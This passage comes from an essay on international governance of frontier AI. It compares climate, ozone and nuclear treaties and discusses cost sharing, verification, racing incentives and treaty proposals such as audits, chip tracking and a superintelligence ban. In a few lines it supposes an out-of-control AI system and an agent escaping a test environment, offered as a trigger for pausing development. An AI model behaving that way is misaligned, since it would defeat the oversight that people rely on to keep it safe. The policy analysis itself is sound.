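China is a leading AI power that calls itself a developing country, with some justification. Its income per person is less than a fifth of that of the United States. It also trails in hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In September 2025 China said it would stop seeking new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, but it kept its developing-country status.

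These are fair arguments about how much China should pay into a common fund, but they do not justify a lower standard of care over its own developers. A government that can make companies register their algorithms can also make them test for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 the Court took into account what a state can actually do. Equal standards also make political sense, since the US Senate rejected lighter climate duties for China and is unlikely to accept lighter AI duties.

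In its 2011 opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber also considered whether developing states such as Nauru owed less care than rich ones when they sponsored mining companies. The Chamber held that the duties were generally the same, because companies might otherwise set up in states with weak rules, which it called sponsoring states "of convenience". It accepted that some duties, such as precaution, could vary with a state's capabilities. A small state with cheap electricity and few rules could attract an AI developer in the same way. Exempting a small state from AI duties could be more dangerous than exempting it from climate targets, because its emissions are small but a single badly supervised AI developer could endanger everyone.

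Chip-making states have leverage even without frontier developers of their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. These three states can slow other countries' AI development but cannot make a foreign company's model safe.

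Climate law offers only limited guidance on the responsibilities of states that supply AI hardware. Governments count emissions where the fuel is burned, so Australian coal burned in Japan appears in Japan's total. But in 2025 the Court suggested that a state assessing a project's climate effects may have to consider downstream effects. By analogy, a state that licenses exports of chip-making equipment might have to consider who will use the chips. The duty of prevention, however, concerns activities under a state's own jurisdiction or control, and a Dutch machine in a Taiwanese factory making chips for a Texas data centre is several steps removed from any harm. A treaty could settle the matter by requiring chip-making states to record large buyers and refuse sales to developers that no government supervises.

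Taiwan could not easily join such a treaty, because it is not a member of the UN and China would object. Fisheries law offers a possible solution, since the commission that grew out of the 1949 tuna treaty now includes Taiwan, under the name Chinese Taipei, as a "fishing entity". Negotiators could create a similar category for places that make chips.

The largest difference from climate talks is what poorer states want. In climate talks they ask for room to emit, and a lighter limit greatly helps a country such as India that still relies on coal. A lighter limit on training frontier models would not help Malawi, where nobody could train one. On AI, poorer states ask instead for chips, data, electricity and the use of good models, so a safety rule that blocks access to these can look like a way to keep those states dependent.

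In January 2025 the US government announced a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, while exempting 18 close partners. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. The rule's stated purpose was security, but a government under the cap could reasonably wonder whether it was meant to protect the world or American companies' lead.

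In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers at Oxford and elsewhere compare this worry to developing countries' fear that emissions limits would stop them industrialising. They also consider the reply that safe AI will eventually enrich everyone, but doubt that a poorer government could accept such a promise, because its country might meanwhile lose both the early benefits and a say in the rules. Their doubt seems right, since a government cannot fund its clinics with gains that are only forecast.

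Limits on dangerous AI development would therefore have to be much the same everywhere, whereas climate treaties give poorer states lighter limits as well as some help. Nearly all the differentiation between states would be in who pays and who receives help.

### Proposals for sharing costs and benefits

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges in 2024. As with the UNFCCC, states would first agree on goals and institutions and leave detailed rules to later protocols. The goals would include sharing the benefits of AI and reducing its gravest risks. Including benefits would give poorer states a reason to join a safety treaty, but a dispute about them could also delay the work on risks, as the Second Committee vote of November 2026 suggests. Separate protocols would help only if the host states could finish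 one, for example on engineered pathogens, while governments were still arguing about chips.

The UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI made narrower proposals in the same year. A capacity development network would link training centres and give officials and researchers in poorer countries access to expertise, computing power and data. A global fund would collect money and in-kind contributions from governments and companies, and Guterres has since suggested an initial target of up to $3 billion. The network would be useful because officials who have learned to evaluate models can also understand warnings about them. The fund's weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A host state could give nothing without breaking a promise, so the fund would not divide responsibilities between states.

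China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes how such a body might work, though the design is the post's, not the Chinese government's. Advanced member states would pay into a technology transfer fund, and members would jointly run a pool of computing power. The post also notes that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ties its members' dues to national income and reviews them every three years.

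If the United States stayed out, which seems likely given its objections to global governance of AI, China would probably be the largest contributor to such a fund. That would be awkward because China claims developing status, although it could call its payments voluntary cooperation among developing countries, as it does with its climate aid. The post's design would give each state an equal voice in the organisation's plenary bodies. Poorer members would gain influence, but the main contributors would probably insist on a separate say over the budget.

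Blomquist and colleagues raise a worry that applies to all these schemes, which is that accountability may weaken if AI safety becomes everyone's responsibility. At present, people mostly hold the leading developers and their governments responsible, which gives a few identifiable actors a clear reason to act. Blomquist and colleagues favour starting with national and regional rules, and note that American safety reforms after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant later fed into international standards.

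The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities is less open to this danger than the idea of a global public good, because it explicitly gives states unequal duties. Even so, a host state could cite the word "common" to complain about other states' failures. A treaty could guard against this by keeping the host state's duty to supervise its developers separate from any shared fund, so that paying into the fund did not excuse poor supervision. The Court's 2025 opinion supports that separation, since it says the duty to cooperate requires more than transfers of money or technology.

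### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives states unequal duties, but it favours the more powerful ones. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties must accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promise to negotiate on disarmament.

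Under an AI version of this bargain, states without frontier developers would agree not to host dangerous development unless they supervised it properly. In return, states with frontier developers would share useful AI with them.

The weak point of trading benefits for restraint is that most states have little restraint to offer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, so it made sense to reward countries for promising not to build them. Few countries could train a frontier model today, and Washington has little reason to reward Malawi for not trying. The bargain makes more sense with states that have money, electricity or talent, such as the United Arab Emirates, India and France. Poorer states would have to offer something else, such as prompt reports of incidents or support for common rules.

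The nuclear bargain also shows that sharing a technology can spread danger. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Researchers disagree about how typical this was. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire the bomb, partly because such programmes attract outside scrutiny and make sanctions more costly.

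AI is harder to share safely than nuclear technology in one respect. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which is usually below 5 per cent for a power station and about 90 per cent for a weapon. No comparable measurement distinguishes a model that helps design vaccines from one that helps design pathogens, because both tasks use the same knowledge.

AI is easier in another respect, because a company can let people abroad use a model without giving them a copy, watch for misuse and cut off an account. The nearest nuclear equivalent is Iran's reactor at Bushehr, for which Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use. Giving people access to a model in this way carries some risk, but much less than publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. The risk of selling chips is somewhere between the two, because the buyer can use them to train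 its own model.

Safety research also varies in how much risk it carries. Blomquist and colleagues think that states can separate some of it, including testing protocols, incident response plans, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms, from work that makes AI more capable. Host states could share these freely. Research on getting models to do what people intend is harder to separate, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

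Refusing access also has risks. A government that cannot use a supervised foreign model may turn to one with published weights, whose developer can neither see misuse nor stop it. Hosted access is therefore probably the best option for leading states to offer, but it would leave poorer states dependent on a foreign company and its government. They would need a guarantee that the provider could suspend the service only for agreed safety reasons and would have to explain its decision. Otherwise a hospital that relied on the model could lose access because of a trade dispute.

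## Whether climate law's weak record counts against the analogy

A fair division of burdens and benefits would not guarantee that a treaty worked. Governments have divided responsibility for climate change since 1992, but emissions have kept rising. One could therefore argue that climate law is a model to avoid. This argument assumes that climate law has underperformed, that treating climate change as a common concern of humankind is part of the reason, and that frontier AI shares the features that caused the failure.

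### Emissions, pledges and Antalya

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, by the estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Together the estimates imply a rise of about 54 per cent, though their methods differ slightly. The Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, puts emissions of carbon dioxide alone in 2026 at 51 per cent above 1990, according to HeadTopics' *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo* (2026).

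Governments have also promised less than their own goal requires. Under the Paris Agreement they aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it too late to avoid exceeding 1.5°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). On the most favourable path UNEP examined, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires governments to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but their current pledges, if all were kept, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent. The path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere this century, roughly eight years of emissions, and UNEP is not sure that this can be done.

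The United States has been an unreliable party throughout. It signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, and it left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The same month, President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the UNFCCC, and Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) describes the administration as still trying to take the country out of UN climate work.

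UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress in projected warming. A year later, UNEP projected warming of 2.6°C if governments kept their pledges, up from its earlier range of 2.3–2.5°C, and attributed the rise to the American withdrawal and revised figures for past emissions. The gap between what governments pledge and what their policies would achieve appeared to shrink, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that emissions rose in 124 countries in 2025 and that the United States accounted for 70 per cent of their combined increase.

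COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November without its main agreement, after almost 50 hours of extra talks. Governments disagreed about whether to reaffirm a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected a draft that did not explicitly mention those fuels. Turkish officials, however, said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to trade provisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision after Saudi and Russian objections, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's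 *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

Governments did adopt 46 decisions at COP31 on matters such as finance and carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They can still agree on how to run funds and markets, but not on what to say about fossil fuels, which cause most of the warming.

### The world without the treaties

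Emissions might have risen further without the treaties. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, their policies put the world on course for just below 4°C of warming this century. By 2025 that projection had fallen to just below 3°C, according to UNEP findings reported by IISD (2025), a research institute that follows the negotiations. UNEP warned that it had changed its methods during the decade, but still called the fall significant. Progress may have stalled. UNEP's projection under current policies was 2.8°C in both 2025 and 2026, and a climate policy tracker that the NewClimate Institute helps run showed little change in its outlook over four years.

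Emissions have also grown more slowly since 2016, by an average of 0.8 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 per cent between 1990 and 2015. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) projects a fall of 0.4 per cent in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, though this is partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Emissions per person are about seven tonnes a year, roughly the same as in 1990, even though the world economy has more than doubled.

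It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused, because we cannot compare the past thirty years with the same period without the UNFCCC. Since 2015 solar power has grown seven times faster than expected, according to Scripps News, mainly because panels became cheap. German subsidies and Chinese factories did much to lower the price, and both governments had motives besides climate, such as jobs and exports. Defenders of the treaties can reply that the Kyoto targets gave European governments a reason to pay for solar power before it could compete.

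The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012) that countries with Kyoto targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7 per cent relative to countries without them. But emissions from what those countries consumed did not fall, because they imported more goods from countries without targets.

All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their commitments. Nine of them did so only by buying credits, and the collapse of Soviet industry had made some targets easy to meet. Still, governments that accepted binding limits mostly kept to them. But too few governments accepted limits, and production could move to countries without them. Climate law has therefore fallen short of its own goals, but it has probably achieved more than the rise in emissions suggests.

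### The label, the treaty or the cost of complying

If the label "common concern" caused weak results, treaties that use it should do worse than treaties that do not, and at first sight they do.

The biodiversity convention calls conservation a common concern of humankind. In 2010 its parties adopted 20 targets for 2020, the Aichi targets, which included halving the loss of natural habitats and preventing the extinction of threatened species. The convention's secretariat found in 2020 that the world had fully met none of them and partly met six. Conservation still saved between 28 and 48 species of birds and mammals after the convention took effect in 1993, Bolam and colleagues (2020) estimated in *How Many Bird and Mammal Extinctions Has Recent Conservation Action Prevented?* The targets applied to the world as a whole, so no particular government was at fault when the world missed them.

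The ozone treaties do not use the "common concern" label, and they have largely solved the problem they address. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve production of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1990 and 1992 they tightened this to a complete phase-out, with more time for developing countries. They banned trade in the chemicals with states outside the treaty, and rich countries set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Every UN member has joined. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

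Three cases cannot establish that the label does harm, especially when the problems differ so much. That claim also needs an explanation of how a phrase in a preamble could weaken a treaty. One possibility is that governments send a problem that belongs to everyone to a forum where everyone must agree, such as COP31. But every state belongs to the ozone treaties too, and their parties can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries and binds even those who voted against. The climate parties decide by consensus because they never agreed on a voting rule, partly owing to opposition from oil exporters, and not because of the preamble.

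Treaty design better explains climate law's weak record. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol made it worth joining, because a state that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers as membership grew. The Kyoto Protocol had binding limits but no such penalty. In 2011 Canada, which was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, announced that it would leave, and it faced no legal consequence.

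The cost of complying may matter even more, because it helps to explain why governments accepted a strict design for ozone but refused one for climate. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares estimates of what each treaty would cost the United States and how much it would benefit. The US government expected the Montreal Protocol to bring Americans benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. For Kyoto, Sunstein used estimates of $12 billion in benefits and $325 billion in costs. Economists now put the damage from climate change higher, but these figures show roughly how the choice looked in Washington at the time.

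A strict treaty can also lower the cost of complying with it. Once governments had committed to phasing out CFCs, DuPont and other chemical companies knew there would be a market for substitutes. They developed them quickly, and compliance became cheaper than many had feared. It helped, though, that replacing the gas in a refrigerator is far easier than replacing the fuels that supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

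Cottier and colleagues similarly suggest that climate law's weak results may be due less to a missing sense of shared responsibility than to missing incentives and poor decision-making structures. Environment ministries and campaigners did much to raise awareness of the problem but did not control most of the policies that would solve it. Cottier and colleagues have a motive to defend common concern, since they want to give it a bigger role, but the ozone case supports their view.

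The label thus seems to have done little harm or good. A pessimist can still fairly complain that it lets governments look committed without giving anything up. The same complaint would apply to a resolution on AI unless governments followed it with limits, incentives and money.

### How AI differs from climate change

Frontier AI has some, but not all, of the features that held climate law back. The table also includes ozone depletion, where international law worked.

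| Feature | Climate change | Ozone depletion | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | Dozens of states, with China at about 30 per cent of emissions and the United States at about 11 | A small group of chemical producers, mostly in rich countries | Two main host states and a few suppliers of chips |
| Cost of restraint | Replacing most of the world's energy supply | Replacing a group of chemicals | Modest for testing and supervision, very high for a halt |
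| Evidence of cheating | Fuel statistics, satellites and air samples | Air samples | Chips and data centres, but not what they compute |
| Time to a binding limit | Nine years from the first Assembly resolution to Kyoto | Two years from the framework convention | None yet |
| Reward for cheating | Cheaper energy | Sales of old chemicals | Possibly a military and economic lead |
| Onset of harm | Gradual | Gradual | Possibly sudden |

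An agreement on AI is easier to reach because there are few decisive actors. Cottier and colleagues cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on Swiss Alpine villages that managed shared land by informal rules. The rules held because the villagers knew one another and could easily spot anyone who cheated. AI, with two host governments and a dozen companies, is closer to that situation than climate negotiations among nearly 200 parties.

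But a treaty among few actors depends more on each of them. After the American departure, the parties to the Paris Agreement still produce more than four-fifths of the world's emissions. An AI treaty without the United States would leave out the country with most of the world's AI computing power. The American record on Kyoto and Paris is therefore a bigger obstacle to an AI treaty than it has been to climate treaties.

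The group may also grow. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $550,000 after five years, which many universities and criminal groups could afford.

#### Cost and verification

The cost of restraint depends on what a treaty requires. Testing and supervision cost a developer little compared with training the model, while a halt to further development would cost much more. In climate policy too, the first cuts cost less than the last, but even a partial cut in emissions reduces warming by a predictable amount. The effect of a partial measure on AI risk is less clear. AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, though a leading developer might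 welcome rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

Verification is harder for AI than for either environmental problem, because scientists can detect countries' emissions in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, but other governments can reasonably estimate who has the means to train a frontier model, because large data centres are visible to satellites and use as much electricity as a city, and only a few factories make the advanced chips. They cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions, and a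 thief could steal a new training method on a memory stick.

Even so, AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons. The 1972 convention banning those weapons has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. A laboratory for growing pathogens can be small and look like any other, whereas training a leading model still requires tens of thousands of chips.

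#### Speed

The Paris Agreement came 27 years after the General Assembly's 1988 resolution. At the same pace, states that recognised AI risk as a common concern in 2027 would reach a comparable agreement in 2054. AI developers release better models every few months, so the slow pace of climate law gives the pessimist more reason to worry than any of its other features.

International law has sometimes moved much faster. After years of fruitless talks about nuclear tests, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks in July 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened them all. Only three governments had to agree, and they left out underground tests because they could not settle how to verify a ban on them. The United States and China could reach a narrow agreement on AI just as quickly.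 It would be harder to keep up to date than a test ban, because a limit that made sense when they signed could be useless two years later.

#### The reward for cheating

Countries can have a strong incentive to leave climate action to others, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide saves a country $50. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne does about $190 of damage worldwide. If a tenth of that damage falls on the emitting country, it loses $19 but still gains $31 overall, while the rest of the world loses $171.

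A state that builds a dangerous AI system bears a larger share of the risk it creates than a state that burns coal does, because an engineered pandemic or an out-of-control system would probably kill its own people too. But the AI system might also give it a military and economic lead that cheap coal could not.

Two states can each race or hold back. In arbitrary units, a state that races alone gains 10 and the other loses 15. If both race or both hold back, neither gains an advantage. Each state that races also adds to the probability of a catastrophe in which both would lose 1,000.

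If each racing state adds a probability of 0.5 per cent, it adds an expected loss of 5 to both. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up 10 worse off than if neither had raced. States face the same problem on climate, and only outside penalties or rewards can solve it.

At 1.2 per cent, the expected loss from each racing state is 12. If a state is sure the other will hold back, it does better to hold back too, because racing alone would bring a net loss of 2. If it expects the other to race, it does better to race too, losing 24 instead of the 27 it would lose by holding back. Both would prefer that neither races, and a treaty only has to give each of them confidence that the other will hold back, which inspections could be enough to do.

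At 2 per cent, each state holds back whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty.

The numbers are invented, and real governments face more than two choices, but the example shows how much a treaty's survival would depend on what governments believe about the danger. President Trump's mockery of the warnings suggests that he sees mainly a race to win. Better evidence about the risk, from the UN panel or governments' own testers, could therefore help an AI treaty more than it helped the climate treaties, whose parties mostly accept the science already.

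#### Gradual and sudden harm

Climate change is slow, so governments have time to correct their mistakes but can usually put off decisions. It also harms countries unequally and may even benefit some at high latitudes, as Cottier and colleagues note, whereas an engineered pandemic would benefit no country.

A sudden accident can produce law quickly, as the Chernobyl explosion did. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal may have had a little of that effect. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel within weeks of learning about them, though other motives could explain the agreement. Relying on accidents is dangerous because the first serious one might be too large to learn from.

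The features that most held back climate law are thus weaker for AI, as long as states ask for supervision rather than a halt. Hidden violations and the prospect of military advantage are more typical of arms control, and climate law offers little guidance on either.

### Proposals for a binding treaty

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI argue for a framework convention. Separate bodies now deal with separate AI issues, and Villalobos and Maas think that one treaty for the whole subject, with rules that states can develop later, could bring more order to these efforts.

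A framework convention need not be as weak as the UNFCCC, though the form makes it easy for governments to stop after the general statements. The parties to the Vienna Convention, which is also a framework convention, failed to agree on limits in 1985. They passed a resolution that set 1987 as the target date for a protocol, and that year they adopted one with binding limits. States can also put firm duties in the framework itself. In the 2003 convention on tobacco, they required health warnings to cover at least 30 per cent of a cigarette packet within three years.

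The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party may apply the convention's obligations to private companies or address the companies' activities through other measures, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect national security. A convention on frontier AI with the same exceptions would miss most of the danger. To avoid climate law's faults, the parties to a frontier AI convention would need to adopt a first protocol, perhaps on warning states of AI intrusions, together with the convention, and agree on a voting rule before their first conference.

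Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a stricter "conditional" AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). States would set a threshold of computation, and any developer that wanted to train a model above it would need audits of the model, its security against theft and the company's management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

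This design is attractive because a government gives up little when it signs. It has to agree only that development should stop if auditors find AI too dangerous to develop, so sceptics who expect the tests to find nothing have less reason to refuse. The design also specifies what must happen if the evidence is bad, which the Paris Agreement does not. The parties to that agreement take stock of their collective progress every five years, but a government that reads the results and does nothing breaches no rule about emissions.

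The difficulty would come if an institute found a serious danger in a model that a company had spent billions of dollars on. The host state would have to stop its own company while a rival state's company continued. The company would have grounds to dispute the finding because the tests are still unreliable. The institutes would also need powers that their present network lacks, and China would have to join it. States could reduce disputes by agreeing in advance on specific findings that would trigger a pause, such as an agent's escape from a test environment, instead of leaving the institutes to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

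The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Its leaders think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. In 2025 its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reference point that South Korean and Chinese regulators use, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using many existing AI systems.

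To make the ban verifiable, the parties would track AI chips and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The limit is low enough that someone who hid a cluster just below it could not train a banned model quickly. One H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations if they ran perfectly without a break, and much longer in practice.

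Better training methods would weaken this protection. If the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then in two years a run within the limit will achieve as much as a run eight times larger does now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore also want the parties to prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. That ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but an idea for a more efficient training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads, and a democracy that made such research a crime would face strong free-speech objections.

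The draft resembles the Montreal Protocol in its binding limits and controls on materials, but its cost would be closer to that of a ban on new oil wells. The Institute's researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. By the reasoning of the two-state example, it would appeal only to governments that already thought the danger was high, and those governments would want the inspections more than the promises. The conditional treaty is a more plausible starting point because it requires less of governments that are still unsure. The chip-tracking system would be useful under either agreement.

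None of these proposals could stop the United States from abandoning an AI treaty, as it abandoned the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The remaining members could penalize departure by restricting trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol does. The chip-making states would have the most leverage. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally, so it is hard to imagine them cutting off the United States to enforce the treaty.
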